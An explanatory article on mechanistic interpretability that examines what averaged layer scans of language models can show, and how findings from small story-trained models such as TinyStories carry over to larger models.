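# From small toy models to larger language models: what aggregate layer scans can and cannot show

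## Small story-trained models, layers and layer scans

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what each part of a neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. Much of the work on language models starts with very small ones, because a person can inspect them nearly in full. The models people use are hundreds or thousands of times larger, so a researcher who finds something in a small model usually wants to know whether larger models have it too. A common way to check is an aggregate layer scan, in which the researcher measures one quantity at every layer of the larger model, averages it over a lot of text, and plots the averages against depth. This produces a single curve per model, which makes models easy to compare but can also lead readers to over-interpret the results.

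### One sentence through four layers

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text, called a token. Common words are mostly one token each, and rarer words are split into several. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, a browser tool for looking inside language models.

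Take the sentence "Jack was hungry so he wanted to", at one token per word, and a model with four layers. The first step swaps each token for a vector, a list of perhaps 128 numbers in a model this small, from a table called the embedding. From then on each of the seven positions has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and the arithmetic really is that plain. No layer replaces the vector. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in:

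h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here t is the position and ℓ is the layer. The two added terms come from the layer's two parts, the attention heads and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. For example, a head working at "to" can take information from the vector at "hungry" and add it to the vector at "to". A position can draw on itself and earlier positions, but not later ones. The MLP block then processes each position separately, passing its vector through a wider row of units called neurons.

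After the fourth layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If training went well, "eat" should have a high probability at the last position.

The same thing happens at every other position. At "wanted", the model predicts the next word, even though that word is already in the prompt. This confused the philosophy graduate students on whom Lincroft and colleagues tried an early tutorial, and it is easy to forget when looking at an averaged plot. Seven positions and four layers give 28 vectors and 28 possible readings, most of which are unrelated to predicting what Jack will eat next.

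### TinyStories and SimpleStories

In early 2023, language models with around 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) could rarely keep English coherent for more than a few words. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, suspected that the breadth of internet text caused this, and that a small model might write coherently if its training text covered a narrower range of things. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a three- or four-year-old would know. To vary the stories, they included in each request a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words, and often a feature such as a dialogue or a bad ending.

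Models with under 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, wrote several paragraphs with nearly perfect grammar. GPT-4 graded a model with four layers and 128-dimensional vectors at 6.91 out of 10 for grammar and 6.60 for consistency. GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters, scored 6.43 and 6.04. The test prompts were openings of children's stories, which matched the small model's training but not GPT-2 large's, so the scores don't measure general ability. That limitation hardly matters for interpretability, where these models are useful because they are small enough to analyse part by part and still produce recognisable language.

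Eldan and Li also examined the models' internals. In a one-layer model with 16 attention heads, some heads attended to tokens a fixed distance back, while others attended based on content. One of these linked "the" and "a" to "banana", which the characters were looking for. In a model with a million parameters, one neuron responded to the first appearance of the story's protagonist. Two neurons from a middle layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, had no apparent role. Two neurons are a very small sample, and Eldan and Li call these findings preliminary.

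*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59% of the stories in TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time". The paper also describes a one-layer model trained on these stories, in which the strongest link from one token to the next was between the start-of-text marker and the word "once". A structure found in a TinyStories model may therefore reflect how GPT-3.5 tends to begin stories rather than a general property of language models.

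Their replacement, SimpleStories, has about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese, written by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt specified a topic, a theme, a style and a narrative feature, which are kept as labels on the story. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of stories. Five models come with the data, ranging from 1.25 million parameters (four layers, vectors 128 wide) to 35 million (twelve layers, vectors 512 wide). *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) still uses the smallest model from the older TinyStories set as its toy case.

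The sizes in SimpleStories model names include all parameters, but those in TinyStories names exclude the embeddings. With embeddings included, TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters, nearly twice as many as SimpleStories-35M. Any plot of results against model size needs to count parameters the same way for both families.

### What small size buys

Small models are practical to train repeatedly. Finke and colleagues report that any of their models trains on a single A100 graphics processor within 12 hours, so a researcher can train another one. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained two-layer transformers on toy tasks, such as picking out the most frequent token so far, and repeated the training from different seeds, the random starting points of a training run. They also train a model twice with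 the same seed and the same order of data, which would be impractical for a model that takes months to train. They use the second run to measure how each training step pushed the model towards the features that the first run ended up with.

Small models' activations also take little space to store. With four layers and vectors 128 wide, the residual stream has 512 numbers per token. A thousand stories of 300 tokens each produce about 154 million numbers, or about 300 megabytes at two bytes per number, which fits on a laptop. In a model with 80 layers and vectors 8,192 wide, such as Llama-3.1-70B, each token produces 655,360 numbers, and the same thousand stories take nearly 400 gigabytes. It is possible to store that much, but people tend to compute an average as the model runs and discard the individual values.

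A small model can sometimes be explained almost fully. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories. In their main model, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model puts a probability of 0.98 on "eat". It kept 95% of that probability when all but 11 of its MLP neurons were set to zero, and a fifth when only those 11 were set to zero. Some of the 11 respond to particular words, some to a character's hunger, and some push directly towards "eat". The method also worked on 14 of 15 further prompts, with a median of 12 neurons.

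That is about as good as explanations of language models get, but ordinary models do not have this enforced sparsity. All 35 models also share one random seed, so they cannot show whether a different seed would have led to a similar circuit.

A model with only four layers can still be hard to analyze. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model, trained on general text instead of stories, into around 10,000 active components.

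### The logit lens

The simplest way to get a reading for one token at one layer is the logit lens, a technique from 2020. Normally the unembedding runs only after the last layer. The logit lens runs it early, on the vector as it stands at layer ℓ:

p(t, ℓ) = softmax( W · LN( h(t, ℓ) ) )

W is the unembedding matrix and LN is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the values. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) writes out this step, but shorter statements of the formula often omit it. At the last layer the formula gives the model's real output, and at earlier layers it gives the output the model would have had if the remaining layers had done nothing. Applying it at every position and layer produces a grid of words. One of the philosophy students gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward"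 ranked highly in the middle of the network, before the final layer gave "co", presumably for "copilot".

The logit lens assumes that an intermediate vector is already in the format the output step expects, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, this is an assumption, and it sometimes fails. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows a prompt on which the logit lens produces nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a lens with a trained translation step for each layer succeeds. A vector can also contain information that the model doesn't use. If a word ranks first at layer 10 and is gone by layer 15, finding out whether it affected the output requires changing the computation, for instance by activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another.

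### Trajectories and averages

The logit lens is one source of numbers among many. Let x(p, t, ℓ) stand for any measurement on prompt p at position t and layer ℓ: the probability of the correct next token, say, or the length of the vector. A token trajectory keeps the prompt and the position fixed and lets only the layer change:

x(p, t, 1), x(p, t, 2), …, x(p, t, L)

An aggregate layer scan averages over prompts and positions, leaving one number per layer:

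S(ℓ) = (1/N) Σₚ Σₜ x(p, t, ℓ)

N is the total number of positions in all the prompts, and the plot of S(ℓ) against ℓ is the layer curve. Variants of this formula can give different values. Some scans average within each prompt first and then across prompts, which gives a token in a short prompt more weight. If a 10-token prompt averages 0.2 and a 30-token prompt averages 0.6, the formula above gives 0.5, while averaging within prompts first gives 0.4. Other scans use only the last position of each prompt.

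The table below shows both kinds of object for three positions in the sentence about Jack. The values are invented, and each is the logit-lens probability of the actual next word.

| Position (next word) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hungry" ("so") | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "wanted" ("to") | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "to" ("eat") | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
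| Mean, S(ℓ) | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Each of the first three rows shows one token's trajectory, and the bottom row shows the scan. The word "to" is easy to guess after "wanted", and its probability jumps at layer 2. "Eat" depends on a word further back, and its probability rises only in later layers. Almost anything could follow "hungry", so the probability in that row stays flat. The scan rises fairly evenly across the layers, though none of the three trajectories does.

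Published scans of larger models look like that bottom row. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applies the logit lens to the last position of each sample and reports the average accuracy per layer. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy reaches 40% in the middle layers, then climbs from layer 21 towards 100%. These percentages are the share of samples with the correct top word at each layer. The curve does not show whether the same samples stay correct from one layer to the next.

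Finke and colleagues ran a different sort of scan on their own small models. At each layer, they merged the residual stream vectors of all the tokens in a story into one vector, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recover the story's labels from it. A plain average did poorly, which they think was probably because it could not filter out uninformative tokens. A learned weighting did much better. This scan never produces a measurement for a single token, so there is no trajectory to recover, even if all the files were kept.

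There are still decent reasons to average. The student with the "pilot" prompt was unsure how to use the result to "draw firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior". Another student made more grids than anyone could look through. A single trajectory is only one example, while a scan can cover thousands of prompts and put models of different sizes on the same axes.

A problem arises when a study's original finding comes from single-token trajectories in the tiny model, such as "eat" appearing abruptly at the last layer, but the study has only S(ℓ) for the larger models. This may happen because the script saved nothing else, because the tool for viewing single tokens works only on the tiny model, or because the curves come from someone else's paper. For a thousand stories of 300 tokens and a four-layer model, a scan reduces 1.2 million values to four, and a huge number of different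 tables would give the same four. Three tokens that each went 0.14, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 would produce the bottom row above. So if a larger model's curve rises gradually, its individual tokens may still be jumping, each at its own layer.

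## Which small-model findings have held in larger models

Suppose a researcher finds that "eat" appears only at the last layer of a four-layer story model, then checks whether this holds in a 32-layer model. It could hold in the sense that "eat" again appears only at the last layer, or in the sense that "eat" appears at layer 20 through heads that do the same jobs in the same order as those in the small model. A layer curve that fits one sense would seem to contradict the other, so the researcher needs to choose between them before plotting anything.

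### Five ways for two models to match

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five axes along which parts of two models can correspond. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers generalise about cell types even though individual networks of cells vary a lot. The table applies the axes to attention heads that attend to the previous token.

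| Axis | What has to match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The job the component does | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Position | The layer number or relative depth | These heads sit about halfway through both models |
| Development | The point in training when it appears | They appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relation | The components it works with | They feed heads in the next layer that continue repeated phrases |
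| Configuration | Its geometry in the weights or activations | Their weights lie in the same region |

Relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers, so layer 3 of 12 and layer 8 of 32 are both at 0.25.

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two components must agree to count as doing the same thing. Agreement on the other axes makes a match more convincing, but components can agree on some and differ on any of the others. For example, two models may contain heads that have the same function but form at different times in training.

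Claims about which numbered head in a layer does a given job won't reliably carry over to other models. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so their numbering is arbitrary. If one model does a job in head 1 of layer 3, a second model of the same design is just as likely to do it in head 5 of that layer.

Trott considers the induction head the most promising candidate for a general component. When "Tom" reappears in a text that has already contained "Tom Smith", an induction head attends to "Smith" and raises its probability as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token, and so records at "Smith" that "Tom" came just before. According to Trott, induction heads match in function, development, relation and relative position across models of various sizes. The match in relation is partly built into the definition, so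 it adds little evidence.

There is also reason to expect induction heads in many models, because they work directly on tokens and repetition, and tracking repetition helps with the task that every language model trains on. There is less reason to expect other models to have the neurons for a character's hunger that Korznikov and colleagues found in a TinyStories model.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

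Trott tested two of the axes, position and development, on Pythia, a set of openly released models from the research group EleutherAI. Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on the same data, about 300 billion tokens, and saved checkpoints throughout. It trained four of the sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M) with nine random seeds each, which gives 36 models.

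Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through each model and scored every head h by how much attention it pays to the token just before:

R(h) = (1/(n−1)) Σᵢ A(i, i−1), with i running from 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, i−1) is the attention from token i to its predecessor. The sum skips the first token, which has no predecessor. If a head working on "Jack was hungry so" gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 of its attention to the previous token, its score is 0.8. Because the score is an average, a head that scores 0.5 might give the previous token half of its attention at every token, or all of its attention at half of the tokens and none at the rest.

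Trott tracked the highest score of any head in each model during training. In all four sizes, this score started to climb at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation. On average, the trajectories had a correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, the score started to climb slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

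The correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that stay near zero and then rise once will correlate strongly. Most of the 16 checkpoints also fall within the first 1,000 steps, and only a handful cover the remaining 142,000. The fitted curve places the onset between steps 512 and 2,000, which is still a narrow window in a run of 143,000 steps. The onsets for all seeds and model sizes fall in or near that window.

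The heads' locations were much less regular. In Pythia-14M, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, Trott found that the heads loosely tended towards the middle layers and that later layers had less previous-token attention. Averaging over seeds can hide where the heads are in each model. Suppose five of nine seeds have a head scoring 0.8 in layer 3, the other four have one in layer 4, and everything else scores zero. The average is then 0.44 at layer 3 and 0.36 at layer 4. A reader could infer from these averages that each model has two mediocre heads, although each has one good head.

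Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not disable any of them to see whether predictions got worse, so the study did not test function, the one necessary axis. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines a less mechanical job, working out which sense of an ambiguous word applies, and reports that candidate heads for this job appeared at similar points in training in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. Its main analyses use one model of each size, and the follow-up across nine seeds covers only the 14M model.

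### Why seeds come before sizes

A researcher who compares one small model with one large model changes both the size and the seed, so either could explain a difference between them. Small models take little compute to retrain, so it makes sense to first measure how much their results vary when only the seed changes.

Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, tested eight structural abilities in an 11.5-million-parameter model trained on text like TinyStories. Three of the abilities rose to a peak and then fell in all five seeds. Accuracy dropped from 74% to 24% on ending sentences, from 87% to 66% on continuing after a modal verb, and from 89% to 64% on adjective order.

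They then trained two more seeds to find where the first of these collapses happens. Activation patching pointed to the first three layers in both, with effects of 38 and 23 percentage points. The smaller effect has a z-score of 1.83, just under the usual significance cut-off of 1.96. When they disabled heads one at a time, they found only one critical head in each seed. Both were in the first layer, but it was the first head in one seed and the second in the other.

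Li and Sreedhar report that the head's identity did not replicate. Since head numbers are arbitrary, the change from first to second means little. Both heads are in the first layer, which is more useful to know, but two seeds are too few to draw a conclusion from. Li and Sreedhar present the work as a source of hypotheses at one small scale and "not a scaling claim", which seems right.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained models on a much larger scale in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 designs with two to twelve layers, with 50 copies of each smaller design and five of each twelve-layer design. To score a head, they compared its attention pattern with that of every head in the same layer of another copy, averaged each pair's similarity over a set of prompts, and kept the highest average. They repeated this for every other copy and averaged the results.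 A score of 1 means that every copy has a practically identical head in that layer.

In an eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 at the first layer, fell to about 0.70 at layer 5, and recovered towards the end. The dip was larger in deeper models and with longer prompts, so a middle-layer head described in one model may not appear in another. In the later layers, the heads that varied most between copies also tended to matter more than their neighbours.

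The residual stream was much more stable across seeds than the heads were. Layer scans usually read the residual stream, so they at least measure something that tends to stay similar when the seed changes. Bali and colleagues also found that heads became considerably more stable when they switched to AdamW, a training method that keeps the weights from growing too large. A training choice with little effect on a model's performance can therefore affect whether the same heads appear in another training run.

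Small models are also sensitive to training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with randomly drawn settings, such as learning rates, and counted how many came close to the best result for their size. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. The regular improvement with size was clear when they tried 256 settings per size, but they could not see it with only 4. They measured prediction error rather than mechanisms. Even so, a tiny model trained once with default settings may be a poor example of its size, and some apparent differences between small and large models may be differences in tuning.

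### One circuit at several sizes

The best-studied case of transfer is indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "After John and Mary sat down, John passed the salt to" with "Mary". In 2022, researchers identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, meaning a small set of components that together carry it out. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name, and the mover heads copy the remaining name.

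*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found all the parts of this circuit in GPT-2 medium, the next size up, but one part behaved differently. In GPT-2 small, the "negative mover" heads attend to all the names and lower the probability of each, perhaps to hedge the prediction. The corresponding head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name and lowers its probability, which makes it the most important head in the circuit. A list of head types would be the same for both models and would miss the biggest difference between their circuits.

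Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these heads for only one kind of sentence. In a second task, the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. About 78% of the most important heads were the same in both tasks. In the colour task, the inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, and the model got only 49.6% right. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood what the heads do, at least in this model.

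Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, covered a wider range of sizes. They found circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training, on four tasks:

- naming the indirect object
- choosing a pronoun that fits a name
- making a verb agree with its subject
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year

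For each model and task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted everything outside it.

Heads of the same type appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the rise in performance on the name task. Individual heads could gain and lose these roles. In Pythia-160M, one head became a mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. When heads lost their roles, others took over and performance held up.

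Their main result is that the algorithm stays the same across model sizes, but they tested this only on the name task, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step of the circuit, they disabled the heads that should matter and divided the effect by the effect of disabling every head that could feed into that step. Most of these ratios were above 50%, and those for the final step were above 70%. At a ratio of 50%, half of the effect comes from heads that the proposed explanation leaves out. The 160M circuit also lacked heads dedicated to detecting duplicates, which the larger models had.

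Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and the number of components ranged from 0.6 for pronouns to 0.9 for years. An explanation with a dozen parts in a small model may therefore be broadly correct for a larger one but leave out many of the components involved. Tigges and colleagues note that they used a single model family and simple tasks that small models can do. Harder tasks may allow more than one good algorithm.

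Tigges and colleagues saw little unlearning in any model, except one weak model on verb agreement. A later study found a conflicting result on one of their four tasks. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) tested pronouns with prompts such as "Sue cried because", where the name calls for "she" but web text as a whole favours "he". Every Pythia model they scored, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, learned to match the pronoun to the name early in training. The smaller models then lost this ability, the smallest most completely, but models with 410 million parameters or more showed no such collapse.

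The two studies used different prompts, which may be the whole explanation. But Tigges and colleagues also averaged over male and female names, which can hide a collapse in performance on one group. Suppose a model favours the right pronoun by 3 points for male names and 1 point for female names, a mean of 2. Later in training, its general preference for "he" strengthens, and the figures become 5 and −1. The mean is still 2, even though the model now favours the wrong pronoun for female names on average.

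Li and Sreedhar also trained their own four-layer models on two kinds of text. The models kept the pronoun rule in all nine runs on TinyStories but in none on web text. In one web-text run, accuracy reached 94% by step 925 and was near zero by step 3,500. The difference appears to come from how often the text illustrates the rule. When they edited TinyStories so that the wrong pronoun always followed a girl's name, the models lost the rule in all three seeds. When they made the same kind of edit to the choice between "a" and "an" at five increasing levels, accuracy fell steadily from 96% to zero. But adding correct examples to the web text, at up to three times the density in TinyStories, did not restore the pronoun rule.

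For a researcher who starts from a TinyStories model, differences in training data are a more basic problem than scale. A single head in the last layer carried 75–90% of the preference for "she" in the runs that kept the rule, but no head carried that much in the runs that lost it. The researcher could describe that head correctly, test it causally, and then fail to find it in a model of the same design and size trained on web text.

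### Where transfer runs out

Some abilities appear only in larger models, so their mechanisms can't be studied in smaller ones. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions by letter. The 70B model scored 68%, while the 1B and 7B models of the same family scored 25% and 26%, about chance for four options. Even on an artificial version that required only finding the letter next to a given word, and no other knowledge, only the 70B model beat chance.

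The methods themselves carried over to Chinchilla, which has 5,200 components, counting 64 attention heads and one MLP block in each of its 80 layers. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components that supplied 80% of the direct effect in favour of the correct option's letter, and patching these 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. Some were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the correct option's letter and copy it.

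Explaining how these heads choose the letter was harder. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the heads track "the nth item in a list". When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the part of the heads' computation that they had isolated recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though the model also did badly on the task. The explanation therefore held for the usual letters but only partly for other labels.

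They also suspected that the 7B model lacked the ability because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard. Much smaller models released since then answer such questions by letter without trouble, which fits that suspicion.

Model size is an even worse guide in a more recent case. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a language model reading text wrapped to a fixed width tracks the number of characters since the last line break. This count forms a smooth curve, called the counting manifold, in the residual stream. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes a search for it in open models from five families. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and checked whether each model predicted a line break where one was due. They then trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the count and recorded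 R², the share of the variation in the count that the probe explains.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.3–19.7% (family range) | 0.363 | 6 of 12 |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 of 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 of 24 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (family range) | 0.491 | 18 of 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 of 36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 of 42 |

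Pythia-410M predicted 63.8% of the line breaks, while GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, predicted only 19.7%. GPT-2 does not show the threshold between 160 and 410 million parameters that the Pythia results alone might suggest. T-Tech attributes the gap to the amount of formatted text in the training data, which is plausible, but they did not test this by retraining.

The probe results don't track the behaviour closely either. The count is slightly easier to read from Pythia-160M than from Pythia-410M, yet the smaller model predicts little more than half as many line breaks. In Anthropic's original result, the signal peaked in very early layers, but it didn't peak in the first two layers of any of the seven models T-Tech probed.

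Differences in prompts can also cause a mismatch between models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on another, such as one with the relevant item in a different place. Pairs of circuits that failed in both directions shared a median of 45% of their strongest connections, compared with 54% for pairs that worked in both directions. The gap is small, so overlap between two circuits is poor evidence that they are interchangeable. Because a circuit can fail when the wording changes, a comparison between two models has to use the same wording for both.

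### The dispute over fully explaining a TinyStories model

Researchers disagree about whether a complete account of a TinyStories model would teach anyone much about a frontier model. Sceptics point out that a wide one-layer model does fairly well on these stories, and that one layer can do little more than learn which words tend to follow particular pairs and triples of words. A full explanation would then be a long list of such rules, which would not show what GPT-4 has that the small model lacks.

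The usual reply is that nobody knows whether large models are more than a much longer list. If someone could rewrite a TinyStories model as readable code, researchers would learn whether an explanation can be much shorter than the weights it explains. Some who take this side would start with models of three or four layers, because one-layer models write stories that don't stay coherent from one sentence to the next.

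*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how closely simple rules match a model's predictions. Each rule keeps, drops or blanks out each of up to seven preceding tokens, then counts which tokens came next in the training data. For "hungry so he wanted to", one rule counts what followed "wanted to", and another counts what followed "hungry", any three words, and "to". For each prediction, Nguyen chose from 378 such rules the one whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The chosen rule and the model agreed on the most likely token for 79% of predictions by a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, and for 68% by a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia.

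These figures benefit from hindsight, since the rule is chosen after the answer is known. A single fixed procedure, which uses the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the training data, agreed with the models 57% and 44% of the time. Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation, because it gives no way to tell in advance which rule will apply.

Nguyen's rules described models of different sizes about equally well. Between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the rules' agreement with the model's predictions went from 79.6% to 79.3% on TinyStories and from 67.8% to 67.7% on Wikipedia, so it depended much more on the text than on model size. Nguyen also found that these simple rules worked best where several training runs gave similar predictions.

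This gives the sceptics some support on TinyStories itself, but it does not settle whether large models are different in kind. A rule that matches a model's top predicted word on Wikipedia is little evidence of how a model writes a proof. On specific findings, the sceptics have the better case so far. The successful transfers described above all began with models trained on general text rather than TinyStories, and the pronoun head shows how much a finding can depend on the stories. Techniques have transferred better, since patching and attribution methods developed on small models worked on Chinchilla at 70 billion parameters.

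### Which axes have the best record

Findings about function have held over the widest range of models. Besides induction heads and mover heads, there is an example found first in a large model and then in a smaller one. Lieberum and colleagues found heads in Chinchilla that collect information from the correct answer and bring it to the end of the prompt, and Merullo and colleagues later found heads with a similar role in GPT-2 medium, on the coloured-objects task. However, a loose description of function is easy to satisfy. The negative mover heads in the two GPT-2 models fit the same description but do noticeably different things.

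The most regular results are about how models develop during training, but nearly all of them come from Pythia, where every size is trained on the same data. If models learn common patterns first, as Tigges and colleagues suggest, then the data partly explains the similar timing across sizes, and a family trained on a different mix of text could develop on a different schedule. Studying development also requires training checkpoints, which most developers of large models do not release.

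There is good but narrow evidence that the connections between a circuit's steps hold in larger models. The steps of the name circuit connect in much the same way from Pythia-160M to Pythia-2.8B, with some substitutions, but few other circuits have had a comparable test.

Researchers have barely tested configuration. The best evidence is the counting manifold, whose shape recurs across models. In six of the seven models that T-Tech probed, three dimensions capture at least 94% of the variation, and in the stronger models that T-Tech fitted, the curve makes about one full turn per line of text. T-Tech also reports the direction of the turn, which differs between models but carries no information because the signs of the axes are arbitrary. More importantly, the team averaged the vectors for each character count before measuring the shape, so the 94% describes 150 average points, and individual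 tokens may lie well away from the curve.

Findings about where in a model something happens have held up least well. Trott's heads moved between layers from seed to seed, and the best layer for the character count ranges from about 14% to 53% of the way through the model. In the LessWrong essay *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, texts on the same topic clustered together at all four layers measured in GPT-2 small, but only at the last of four in Gemma 2 9B. The essay reports moderate confidence in extending its findings to other models. Comparing where two layer curves peak or jump therefore tests the property on which models agree least. It is informative if the peaks line up across several seeds and model families, but if they don't, the larger model may still be doing the same job at a different layer.

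## How to run a layer scan across models of different sizes

A layer scan's result depends partly on how the researcher defines depth, which tokens go into the average and what counts as a high value. These choices are easier to justify if the researcher makes them before seeing any curves.

### Write the prediction down

Suppose the correct next word becomes the logit lens's top prediction only at the last layer of a four-layer story model. To test whether this holds in larger models, the researcher has to restate it as a claim about a number the scan produces. For example, the claim might be that in each of six larger models, the correct word is the top prediction for fewer than 20% of prompts at every layer before relative depth 0.75.

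The researcher should also write down what would count against the claim (say, two models that pass 50% before that depth), what would leave it undecided, and how to handle prompts that a model gets wrong. On those prompts, the correct word may never become the top prediction, so there may be no layer to record.

A dated file in a public repository is enough to record the planned comparison before the scan. The main reason to record it is that a scan offers many curves to choose from. With four measurements, three choices of token position and two ways to align depth, a researcher can draw 24 curves per model, and at least one will probably resemble the small model's curve.

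### Choose the measurement

| Measurement | Example | Suits findings about | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout accuracy | Share of prompts whose correct next word ranks first under the logit lens | When an answer becomes readable | The model may not use what a probe can read |
| Geometry | Angle between a vector before and after a layer | How vectors spread out or turn | Values depend on vector width, sample size and a few very long vectors |
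| Attention pattern | Share of attention on the previous five tokens | Which tokens a layer draws on | An average over heads can hide one strong head |
| Ablation effect | Change in the output when the model skips a layer | Which layers the output depends on | One layer is a twelfth of a 12-layer model but a 48th of a 48-layer model |

It is safest to reuse the measurement behind the original finding, because different measurements can change at different depths in the same model. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, trained probes to judge whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked around the middle, where the logit lens's predictions were only beginning to narrow. Comparing a probe curve from one model with a logit-lens curve from another would therefore show a difference in depth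 that came from the measurements rather than the models.

A layer scan can also report the maximum effect instead of the mean. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B and recorded the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, because some late layers might matter only rarely. But the maximum tends to grow with the number of tokens, so comparing models requires using the same number of tokens for each.

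A layer scan can show a false jump at the last layer because of how the software stores hidden states. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) points out that the last of GPT-2's stored hidden states has already gone through the final normalisation, unlike the earlier ones. A script that treats them all alike therefore compares vectors from before and after that step. The effect can be large. In T5, an older Google model, normalising the last block's raw output improved token recovery by 38 percentage points. Anyone testing a claim about the last layer should first check whether its stored state has already been normalised.

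### Fix the prompts and token positions

Every model should read the same text, but two tokenizers may split it differently. If the measurement concerns one word, the researcher can use only words that are a single token in every model, which favours common words. They can also take the reading at the word's last token, by which point the model has processed the whole word. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the last token for Pythia and a second model family. This choice made little difference, because only eight of the words split into several tokens in the second family and none did in Pythia.

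If the measurement uses every position, the number of tokens can change the result. For example, effective rank estimates how many directions a set of vectors spreads over. With the vectors' mean subtracted, effective rank can't exceed the number of tokens minus one, so a tokenizer that splits a prompt into 130 tokens instead of 100 raises the maximum from 99 to 129.

The researcher also has to choose between scanning only the last position, which gives one reading per prompt, and scanning all positions, which gives far more data but mixes easy and hard predictions. The first token needs a separate decision because it often has massive activations, which are values thousands of times larger than usual.

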